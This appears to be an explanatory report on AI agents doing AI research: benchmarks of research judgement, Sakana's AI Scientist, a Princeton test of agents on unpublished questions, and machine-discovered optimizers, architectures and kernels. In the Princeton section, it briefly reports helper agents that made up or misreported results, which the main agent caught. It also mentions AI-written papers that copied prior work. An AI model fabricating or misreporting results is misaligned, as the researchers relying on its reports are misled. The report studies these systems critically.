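Suppose a research agent generates 100 ideas, of which 10 are sound. With the ordinary instructions, an average model would approve about 9 of the sound ideas and 67 of the weak ones, so only 12% of the agent's experiments would be worth running, compared with 10% if it chose ideas at random. With the strict instructions, the share would rise to about 17%, but the model would reject more than six of the ten sound ideas.

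The conference's reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their scores for soundness. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 65% of those that the researchers called unsound. But only one researcher judged each proposal, so the experiment doesn't show how often two experts would agree.

The models can spot gross errors. When Ho and colleagues replaced experiments in 100 sound proposals with ones that plainly didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models struggle with subtler flaws, which are also the most likely to survive into a real research plan.

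### Sakana's AI Scientist

Sakana AI, the company behind the AI CUDA Engineer, built the AI Scientist to carry out the whole process without people. It works in four stages:

1. A language model proposes an idea and searches a database of published papers, up to ten times, for anything similar.
2. It writes code and runs experiments. The first version, from 2024, started from code templates that people had written. The second, from 2025, needs no template and explores many versions of an experiment as branches of a tree.
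3. It analyses the results, draws the charts and writes the paper.
4. A language model reviews the paper.

In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers written by the second version of its system to a workshop at ICLR, where the reviewers did not know who had written each paper. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so one in three is below the usual rate, although three papers are too few to conclude much. Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference, which is harder to get into, but people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

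Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that peer review is a poor test of such systems. Machine-written papers cost little to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. Reviewers' decisions also involve a lot of luck. NeurIPS, another leading conference, has twice given the same papers to two separate committees, and found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

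Three of the ten papers that Sakana presented as examples of work by the first version of The AI Scientist were among the confirmed cases of copying in Gupta and Pruthi's study. The system's search for similar work in the first stage and its review in the last are both supposed to catch such copying.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues, led from Princeton University, ran a test that relies less on luck. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public, and gave each team's research question to an AI agent. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and people who had spent months on the same question graded its paper. The human share is 2, because people chose the question and graded the paper but let the agent decide what to try.

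One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data differed from the old in a way that made the predictions less accurate, and it had to work without access to the right answers.

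Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, a separate computing budget, and web access. They could send drafts to several AI reviewers, including one that was given only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. A year earlier, *EXP-Bench* (2025) had tested agents on 461 tasks taken from published AI papers, and they completed only 0.5% of the full experiments. The tasks are different, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

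The agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no faked results in the final papers. Helper agents made up or misreported a result five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five main traits by hand. The agent also trained the model on text full of words typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting such words, so the measurement was partly circular. Its method was no better than an existing one.

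Viet Nguyen reviewed the TabPFN paper. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap". He added that in his experience these signals don't work, so the agent may have been right about the ones it tried. The agent also proposed a different kind of alarm, which Nguyen thought was a copy of published methods or a part of them.

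Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' first attempts, but reacted badly when those ideas ran into trouble. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days documenting the failure. The agents ruled ideas out using small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and small tests often miss real effects. Because they tried their most ambitious idea first, they tended to end up with the least interesting one.

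The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds of review, and it raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made. But it listed serious objections alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats rather than designing better experiments. Both agents also gave too much weight to one lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts, and each spent less than half of its $3,000.

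This seems to conflict with SoundnessBench, where models approved too much. Part of the reason may be that a finished paper shows weaknesses that a plan doesn't, as in the experiment where ideas were carried out. The AI reviewer was also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Because both papers were bad, the results don't show whether it would have recognized a good one. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier evidence that model-written reviews concentrate on technical validity and focus less on novelty than experts do.

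Kirgis and colleagues also gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding tool, to check whether the problem was specific to one model. The agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It again produced a negative result with nothing new in it, but it found and used real data that had changed over time, which the first agent had mostly failed to do.

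### How far two cases can go

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, had their own answers in mind, and were co-authors of the study. Africa noted privately that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a complaint an outside reviewer would not have made. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They disclose this and have released the reviews and many of the logs so that others can check their interpretation.

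The set-up may also have made the agents look worse. They had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which could have pushed them towards writing up negative results. The human teams had months and far more computing time. That advantage matters less than it might, because the agents with Opus 4.8 left much of their budget unused, and the reviewers complained about the choice of experiments rather than the number.

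Before the runs, the team asked twelve collaborators what they expected. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the original authors would give at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections weren't very surprising. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about the engineering wrongly expected an agent to get stuck in errors that it couldn't fix.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Their results so far cover only the models of mid-2026 on two questions.

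### A separate ability, or a later start?

These findings have two possible explanations. Judgement about research may be a separate ability that improves little as models get better at coding and mathematics. Or it may be improving in the same way from a lower starting point, in which case agents would choose experiments well a year or two after learning to run them.

The case for a separate ability rests partly on how models learn. Training can reward code and proofs that pass an automatic check, but a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, and even then the result may depend on luck. Chen and colleagues mention a related problem, "scientific amnesia", in which agents get better results from one research campaign to the next without building up any knowledge of method. Kirgis and colleagues point to a test by Epoch AI in which leading models played a complex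 board game 30 times and kept notes, but did not improve. An agent that doesn't learn from its failures will have trouble developing judgement, even if it writes good code.

The best evidence for steady improvement is in the SoundnessBench results for individual models. Each model's score here is the percentage of weak proposals it rejects plus the percentage of sound ones it approves, so guessing would score about 100 and perfect judgment 200. With the ordinary instructions, GPT-4o, from 2024, scores 104 and the much newer GPT-5.4 scores 139. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 112 and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores 122. With the strict instructions, the improvement disappears. GPT-5.4 falls to 100 because it rejects everything, and the newer Gemini does slightly worse than the older one. The models' standards change too much with the wording of the instructions for them to be trusted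 to allocate a research budget.

More computation also helped in the Princeton experiment. In trial runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and produced papers too poor to send to the original authors. With extended reasoning it wrote better papers, but it still gave up on ideas too early.

On balance, models seem to be getting better at noticing flaws in a plan they are given. There is much less sign that they are getting better at recognizing that an approach has failed and coming up with a better one, which the two agents failed to do. The evidence on this is thin, because nobody has yet given the same open-ended questions to several generations of models and had the same experts grade the results. That experiment would separate the two explanations better than any existing one.

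It is also uncertain how much this kind of judgement matters for AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a well-defined score, such as a model's error after a fixed amount of training. Agents with poor judgement can still do a lot of the work on improving a score, because they can see from each training run whether the last idea helped.

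## Network designs, optimizers and learning rules found by AI

A better learning method may be the most valuable thing an AI system could invent for AI. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that a kernel stops getting faster once it reaches the limits of the hardware, whereas a better learning rule makes every later training run more efficient, including the one that produces the next AI system. Researchers have used machines to search for such methods for about ten years. On small models, the methods found have often outperformed those the search started from, but other people have adopted few of them for large models.

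### Neural architecture search

A network's architecture is the plan of its layers and the connections between them. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2017) describes how two Google researchers had one network design others:

1. A "controller" network writes out a design as a series of choices, such as how many filters each layer has and how large they are.
2. The system trains a network with that design to classify small photographs, then measures its accuracy on photographs kept out of the training.
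3. The controller adjusts its own weights so that it becomes more likely to make the choices that led to accurate networks.

The search trained 12,800 networks, using 800 graphics processors at a time. The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test photographs, 0.09 percentage points less than the best comparable human design. Later methods cut the search to about a day on one processor by having all the candidates share one set of weights instead of training each one from scratch.

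To test how much the search method contributes, Li and Talwalkar (2019) drew designs at random from the search space used by DARTS, a leading method, and kept the best. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, they reported that the designs chosen this way misclassified 2.85% of the photographs on average, compared with 2.76% for DARTS. On a language task, random search did slightly better than DARTS. They also examined 12 recent papers on new search methods and found that none had enough released material for its results to be reproduced exactly.

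As with AM and Lisp, most of the credit therefore belongs to the people who defined the search space. The technique was still useful for fitting networks to particular hardware. Google used it to help design MobileNetV3, a family of image networks for phones, and engineers then improved the networks by hand.

### AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) was an attempt to remove most human design choices from the search space. Each candidate program had three parts, for setting up memory, making predictions and learning from examples, and all three started empty. Evolutionary search then added, removed and changed simple mathematical operations, such as multiplying two lists of numbers. The paper reports that the search eventually produced a small neural network that learns by gradient descent, the standard training method. It also found several known techniques, such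 as adding noise to the examples.

The best program correctly classified 84.1% of heavily shrunk photographs, compared with 82.2% for a small network designed by hand. Researchers already knew most of the program's parts. Starting from nothing also took a lot of computation, because even for a simple task, as few as one program in a trillion may work. The search therefore had to use tests that ran in a fraction of a second, which cannot show whether a method would work on a large model.

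### The Lion optimizer

Lion is the best-known learning rule found by a machine. It is an optimizer, the part of a training program that determines how to change each weight. Training calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how the model's error would change if that weight went up or down. Most language models use the Adam optimizer, usually in a version called AdamW.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) describe the search in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. Instead of an empty program, the team at Google started from AdamW. Evolutionary search altered the program, and small, fast training runs scored the variants. Many of the winners did badly on larger tasks, so the team retested them on a series of increasingly large ones. The whole search took about 3,000 days of computing on single Google AI chips. People then deleted the lines that made no difference, which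 left a rule short enough to set beside AdamW:

```
AdamW                                  Lion
m = β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g                  c = β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
v = β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²                 w = w − η·(sign(c) + λ·w)
w = w − η·(m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λ·w)         m = β₂·m + (1 − β₂)·g
```

Here w is a weight and g is its gradient. AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient (m) and another of its square (v). The hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero. The learning rate η sets the step size, λ sets how strongly weights are pulled towards zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

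AdamW takes smaller steps when a weight's gradient fluctuates. If the gradient alternates between 3 and −1, its average is 1 and its average square is 5, so AdamW moves the weight by about 1/√5, or 0.45, times the learning rate η. Lion uses only the sign of the average and moves the weight by the full η, so it needs a learning rate three to ten times smaller. Lion also stores one number per weight instead of two, which saves about 28 gigabytes of memory for a model with 7 billion weights if each number takes four bytes.

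Earlier optimizers also used the sign of the gradient. Lion's main novelty is that it uses one average to compute the step and a slower one to track past gradients.

The Lion team reported its largest gains on image models. Lion needed up to five times less compute than Adam to train an image classifier and up to 2.3 times less to train an image generator. For language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters, the team reported only that Lion matched the usual optimizers or did somewhat better. Google also put Lion into the system that predicts which search advertisements people will click on.

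Later comparisons on language models found that Lion sped up training little or not at all. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned ten optimizers separately on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Changing only the learning rate in one widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, so a new optimizer could seem twice as fast only because its inventors had compared it with that recipe. Lion performed about as well as a well-tuned AdamW. *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (Zhao, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) had already found that Lion and Adam perform comparably.

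These comparisons don't cover the image models behind Lion's largest claims. For language models, Lion's remaining advantage is that it saves memory. That was enough for at least one outside company, MosaicML, to use Lion to train its MPT-7B and MPT-30B language models in 2023.

### DiscoRL

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using rewards. Researchers normally write the rule that turns a reward into a change in the system's weights. A team at Google DeepMind had a neural network learn this rule from experience (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Nature, 2025).

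In DiscoRL, many small networks play video games. Each player outputs a move and some extra predictions with no predefined meaning. A separate meta-network uses what happens next to set targets for all of these outputs, and the player adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets. After several such updates, the system calculates how to change the meta-network so that the players would have earned more reward. Once trained, the meta-network serves as the new learning rule.

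The version of the rule trained on 57 Atari games beat existing rules on those games, including Google DeepMind's own MuZero. It then beat all published methods on ProcGen, a set of games it had never encountered. This is a stronger held-out test than most machine-found methods have had, because both the games and the data were new. Training the rule took 64 hours on 1,024 processor cores, a modest amount of computing for a large laboratory.

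Unlike Lion, the rule is itself a network, so nobody can write it out in three lines, and the researchers could only study how it behaves. They found, for example, that the extra predictions tend to spike shortly before important events such as large rewards.

Google DeepMind has released the rule, but no company is known to have trained a language model with it. Games give frequent rewards, while a language model working on a mathematical problem may get a single reward at the end of a long answer, so a rule that works in games may not work for language models.

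### ASI-Arch and ASI-Evolve

In newer systems, language models write the candidate designs. In July 2025 a group centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University announced one such system, ASI-Arch, in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025). It searched for better versions of attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. In ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. In "linear" attention, the work only doubles, because the model keeps a running memory of fixed size. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a linear attention design made by humans, and the group reported 106 better designs after 1,773 experiments.

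Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, from the same group, report 105 such designs after 1,773 rounds. The matching totals suggest that this is largely the same search with larger tests added, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. The candidates went through three stages:

| Stage | Model size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | About 20 million parameters | 1,350 candidates |
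| Verification | About 340 million parameters | 105 beat DeltaNet |
| Large-scale test | About 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens of text | Five chosen designs, the best 0.97 points above DeltaNet |

The gain of 0.97 points is an average over 14 benchmarks, eight of which the system had also used during its search. On those eight, the best design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points, but on the six held-out benchmarks its lead was only 0.25. The five designs averaged about 0.3 points above DeltaNet on the held-out benchmarks, and one scored below it. The published table gives a single score per design and benchmark with no margin of error, so a lead this small could be due to chance.

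Xu and colleagues call the gain nearly three times that of the best recent human design, Mamba2, which beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reported this as "nearly three times faster at improving itself", but the paper compares the size of the gains, not the time taken to find them. The measured gains from human designs also vary a lot between laboratories. In Xu's tests, the human-designed Gated DeltaNet did slightly worse than DeltaNet, but its inventors had found it about three points better on the same eight benchmarks, with models of the same size. The difference between those two results is several times larger than the gain from the best AI-generated design.

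The system also had a lot of help from human research. Before the search, the team gave it about 150 notes from 100 papers on efficient attention. The team counted 51.7% of all the designs as derived from these notes, 38.2% as derived from the system's earlier experiments and 10.1% as original. Among the 105 successful designs, it counted only 6.6% as original. Xu Weixian, who led the work, said in an interview quoted by New Atlas that "the initial experimental purpose and core ideas are always proposed by humans".

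It is also unclear whether the new designs would save compute. The system wrote them without optimized kernels, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the designs may run more slowly than the best human ones even with such kernels. Alibaba built Gated DeltaNet into its Qwen3-Next model in September 2025, but no company is known to have used any of the 105 new designs.

In a larger test, ASI-Evolve wrote rules for cleaning a collection of web text used as training data. Models with 3 billion parameters trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.1 points over 18 benchmarks, compared with 40.2 for the uncleaned text and 42.4 for DCLM, the best of the human-curated collections. The rules were useful but hardly new, since they mostly removed duplicates and leftover web code and tidied the formatting.

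### Variants of GRPO

Several groups have had AI look for a better version of GRPO, a rule from the Chinese company DeepSeek that many laboratories use to train models to reason. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer earns a reward r. GRPO then gives every answer an "advantage":

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose that one answer in eight is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. Then μ is 0.125 and σ is about 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one gets about −0.4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

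POISE, a system from Fudan University, used Gemini 3 Pro to propose, program and assess changes to this rule. Xia, Zhang and colleagues report in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) that POISE tried 63 variants on a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The best variant raised the model's weighted average score on six problem sets from 47.8 to 52.5.

This gain is less reliable than it looks. The search picked its winners using the same weighted average, so the score includes some selection error. About 70% of the gain also comes from one contest, AIME 2025, where the share of problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, or only five more of the 30 problems.

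"Analytic-variance scaling", one of the two mechanisms that POISE is said to have discovered, may not be a discovery. It replaces σ with the square root of the difference between the average squared reward and μ², which equals σ by a standard identity. As published, the two formulas differ only in how they avoid dividing by a very small number. Xia and colleagues note that the same variant also had a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a lower randomness setting, and that the gain reflects all the changes together. The other mechanism, which excludes badly formatted answers when calculating μ and σ, does change the rule.

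The search record shows why it can help to keep weak candidates. The best variant descended from one that scored 44.2, well below ordinary GRPO. In 11 of 21 comparable rounds, the strongest descendant came from a parent other than the highest-scoring one selected.

ASI-Evolve also searched for learning rules better than GRPO, starting from notes on ten papers about the same problem. Its best rule raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 67.5% to 80% on one mathematics test and from 20% to 31.7% on another. All the scores on the first test are multiples of 2.5%, so it probably has 40 questions, which would make the gain five questions. Two of the five rules in the published comparison were little or no better than GRPO on most of the tests.

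### Testing ideas by running them

The Stanford researchers who found that AI ideas lose their appeal once somebody carries them out have since automated the carrying out. In Si, Yang and colleagues' *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a language model proposes a batch of 50 or 80 ideas, writes the code for each, and sees how well they did before it proposes the next batch. There were ten rounds and two tasks:

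| | Accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model after training on mathematics | Time to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The first task started from an implementation of GRPO, and the human result came from a class of Stanford graduate students. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler rule, without two of GRPO's safeguards against large changes, worked better in this set-up, and then tuned the settings precisely. The researchers classified the winning idea as tuning, although the model's best new algorithm came close, with 67.4% accuracy. The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high because they come from the same questions that the search used to choose its winners.

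The second task came from a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly halved the training time by combining several changes to the network with better settings and averaging weights from different points in training. People had been competing for more than a year, and their training was over nine times faster than Claude's. Yang (2026), whose doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI* includes this work, concludes that AI can search a larger space of learning algorithms than people can explore by hand. The contest results suggest that a larger search doesn't necessarily produce a better result.

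The search passed a version of the check that Li and Talwalkar had applied to architecture search. With GPT-5, it clearly beat the best of an equal number of ideas proposed without feedback. But the results with GPT-5 and Sonnet soon stopped improving, and only Opus kept finding better ideas.

Si and colleagues also used the results to train a model to generate better ideas. Its ideas improved on average, but its best ideas did not, because it learned to favor safe ideas. On the speed task, two simple ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start of training and 119 of 128 by the end. This is a problem because research depends more on occasional excellent ideas than on a good average.

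Some of the models' ideas closely resembled papers published within the previous three months. This suggests that the models can reach the frontier of research, but also that people would have had these ideas anyway. Si and colleagues did not test whether any of the gains hold on larger models or other data.

### AI4AI-Bench

AI4AI-Bench, published in August 2026, measures whether AI systems change how a model learns or only adjust the settings. It has ten research projects, each with a working program and a different kind of training algorithm. An AI agent has four hours on one NVIDIA B300 processor to improve each program and can check its progress with a quick test. The organizers then run the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with a test the agent could not run.

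A score of 0 means the model is useless, 0.1 means it is as good as one from the original program, and 1 means it is perfect. Chi and colleagues tested six AI models at various levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 29 configurations and 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 0.250, which closes about a sixth of the gap between the original programs and a perfect score.

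These numbers understate the agents' ability, because a perfect score is out of reach on most of the tasks. A perfect score on one task would require a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve every problem in a hard mathematics contest. The benchmark also has no human attempts for comparison. The comparison with the original program is more informative, and 124 of the 290 attempts (43%) scored below it. On the task of training a model to write code, only two of the 29 configurations visibly beat the original, one of them by a tenth of a percentage point.

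Chi and colleagues could classify the changes in 263 of the agents' submissions, excluding those from one model, Kimi K3. Of these, 141 only adjusted how the training ran, such as its length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learns and scored higher on average, at 0.226 compared with 0.126. This doesn't prove that changing the algorithm caused the higher scores, because stronger AI models attempted it more often. With more reasoning effort, such attempts rose from 8% of submissions at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

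The largest gains came from redefining the task. In one project, a model learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban through GRPO, a trial-and-error method, and solved 17% of the test boards. The agents that reached 100% instead used a solver to calculate the best moves and trained the model to copy them. This was sensible, but it works only where a program can already calculate the answer. Without Sokoban, the average for submissions that changed how the model learns falls from 0.226 to 0.182.

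Another project removes 70% of a language model's weights while trying to keep it accurate. The original program doesn't retrain the model afterwards, and an agent did far better by adding that step, which engineers already know helps a model recover from such cuts. Chi and colleagues conclude that today's agents mostly "recover a competent default" instead of designing something better than what people have.

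### Why small tests can mislead

No one has published a test of any machine-found rule for training language models at close to the size of today's largest models. Whether the rules' gains would hold at that size depends on how those gains change with compute.

A model's error typically falls as a power of the compute used to train it. Suppose the old method has an error of a × C^(−α) at compute C, and the new one has b × C^(−β). To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

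gain = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If α and β are equal, the gain is the same at every size. If β is 10% larger than α, each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 100^0.1, or about 1.6. If β is 10% smaller, the same increase divides the gain by about 1.6. A method that saves compute by a factor of 1.4 on a small model would then waste compute on a model trained with a hundred times as much.

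An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed the main innovations of that period one at a time from small models and could explain less than a 10-fold gain. Adding other innovations from published work still brought the total to less than 100-fold.

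Most of the missing progress came from the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models. When Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with every increase in compute, while most other innovations gave about the same gain at every size. Counting the effect of scale, they could account for a factor of 6,930. Much of this figure is an extrapolation, because they could not afford to train an LSTM at the largest scale.

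If they are right, a search that scores its candidates on small models may keep a method whose advantage disappears at scale, or reject an architecture as important as the Transformer because it shows little advantage on a small model. Optimizers illustrate the first problem: the fastest ones that Wen and colleagues tested, all designed by humans, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

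Testing finalists at a larger size, as ASI-Evolve did, protects only against the first mistake. A better search would train each promising candidate at several sizes and rank the candidates by how their results change with size. That would take more compute per candidate, so the search could try fewer candidates.

### What large models are known to use

Some large models with published designs use components found by machines. The most common is Swish, a function that multiplies a number by a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the number. *Searching for Activation Functions* (Ramachandran, Zoph and Le, 2017) describes the automated search that Google researchers used to find it. Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models each include a layer built around Swish. But people had already proposed the same function under another name in 2016, so the search drew attention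 to an existing function.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B uses a different function, the squared ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and squares the rest. Another automated search at Google had found in 2021 that it helped train Transformers with less compute. NVIDIA also used architecture search to cut Meta's Llama 3.1 from 405 billion parameters to 253 billion, by choosing for each layer from a list of replacements that take less compute to run. This is closer to optimizing than inventing, because people wrote the list.

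The record for the methods described above is thinner:

| Method | Largest published test | Compared with | Known reproduction or use by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Tiny image classifiers | Small hand-designed networks | No known use in large models |
| Lion | 30 billion parameters, at MosaicML | Adam and similar optimizers | Used for MPT-7B and MPT-30B; others found no clear speed gain on language models |
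| DiscoRL | Small game-playing networks | MuZero and other human-designed rules | None known for language models |
| ASI-Arch and ASI-Evolve | 1.3 billion parameters for attention, 14 billion for learning rules | DeltaNet and GRPO | None known |
| POISE | 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | None known |
| Execution-guided search | 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO and a small-model training contest | None known |

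Human inventions have spread faster. The optimizer Muon came out of the same small-model training contest in late 2024, and by July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. So a company may adopt a new learning method within a year if it works well.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the leading closed models use designs found by AI, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the optimizers, learning rules or layer designs of their best systems. Chen and colleagues write that, for self-improvement in general, outsiders see only what the laboratories choose to release. A company would have a strong commercial reason to keep a much better learning rule secret, whether its AI or its engineers had found it.

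## Faster code, chips and data centres designed with AI

Companies are more willing to discuss inventions that make a learning method cheaper to run without changing the method itself. Google has published the most about these, mainly about using AlphaEvolve on its own training programs, data centres and chips. Engineers can time a faster program on the real hardware and workload, so they don't have to guess whether a gain on small models will hold on large ones.

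### A faster kernel for training Gemini

An AI chip has a small, fast memory beside its calculating units and a larger, slower one further away. Large matrices don't fit in the fast memory, so a kernel that multiplies them cuts them into tiles and works on a few at a time. If the two matrices are n by n and the tiles are b by b, the kernel copies about 2n³/b numbers into the fast memory. Doubling b therefore halves the copying, as long as the tiles still fit. The best tile size also depends on the shape of the matrices, the details of the chip, and the operations before and after.

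Engineers can search again for the best tile sizes whenever the shapes change, which interrupts research, or they can write a rule that picks reasonable sizes for any shape. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for one of the kernels used to train Gemini. Its evaluator timed each candidate on Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The engineers collected the shapes that the kernel's users needed, ran the search on half of them and kept the other half to test the result.

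Novikov and colleagues report that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. They write that this kind of work takes engineers several months without AlphaEvolve and days with it, though Google wrote in its announcement that it takes weeks without AlphaEvolve. Gemini models wrote the rule, so this is a documented case of an AI system shortening its own training.

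The 23% shrinks to 1% because the kernel is a small part of training. If a part takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

new total time / old total time = (1 − f) + f/s

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. With s = 1.23 and a new total of 0.99, f is about 0.05, so the kernel must have taken about 5% of training time. Even a kernel that took no time would have saved only about 5%. Another 23% speed-up would save only about 0.8%, because the faster kernel is now a smaller part of the total.

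Larger savings have to come from many separate improvements. If each one cuts the remaining training time by 1%, it takes about 69 of them to halve the total, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. A single 1% cut is still worthwhile at Google's scale, because it would save $1 million on a training run that costs $100 million.

### Attention, scheduling and a circuit

AlphaEvolve also edited the low-level instructions for FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention part of a language model, making it up to 32.5% faster. The Decoder describes this best case as a result from benchmark tests, and Google has not said how much time the change saves overall. If attention took 20% of a model's running time, a kernel 1.325 times as fast would save about 5% of the total.

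The data-centre invention is a formula. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle, so a poor choice of machine strands capacity. AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google was already using and produced this score:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Among the machines that can run the job, Borg favours the one with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, because the job would use half of each. A machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free scores −5.8. The job goes to the first machine, because placing it on the second would leave 72 gigabytes free with only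 2 processors to use them.

The search scored candidate rules in a simulator built from records of past workloads, and the engineers then tested the best one on recent workloads not used in the search. After Google installed the rule everywhere, its measurements matched the simulator's results. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It covers only processors and memory, so much of the recovered capacity is probably in ordinary servers rather than AI chips. The engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read and debug it.

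The third invention was a change to a TPU circuit that helps multiply matrices. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from the circuit's description, which was written in Verilog, a language chip designers use. The designers checked that the circuit still worked and included the change in a forthcoming TPU. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement. AlphaEvolve therefore found the saving earlier but probably made little difference to the finished chip.

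### What Google added in 2026

A year later, in May 2026, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In the same account Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called one of its circuits "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon. Google did not say how much the circuit saves, or whether it is the one from 2025. The new uses closest to computing and AI training were:

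| User | What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Rules for which data to keep in fast memory | Two days of work instead of months |
| Google | The Spanner database | 20% less data written to storage for each request |
| Google | Compilers, which turn code into machine instructions | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage |
| Klarna, a payments company | Training of one of its largest Transformer models | Twice as fast, with a better model |
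| Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists | Models of the forces between atoms | About four times as fast, in both training and use |
| Substrate, a chip-making company | Simulations of how light prints circuits on a chip | Several times as fast |

All of these figures come from Google, which now sells access to AlphaEvolve. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* noted that nobody outside the company could try the system when the 2025 results came out. Other companies can now run it on their own code, but the kernel, the scheduler and the TPU circuits remain inside Google. The 0.7% and 1% figures are still credible because they are small and Google relies on the changes itself.

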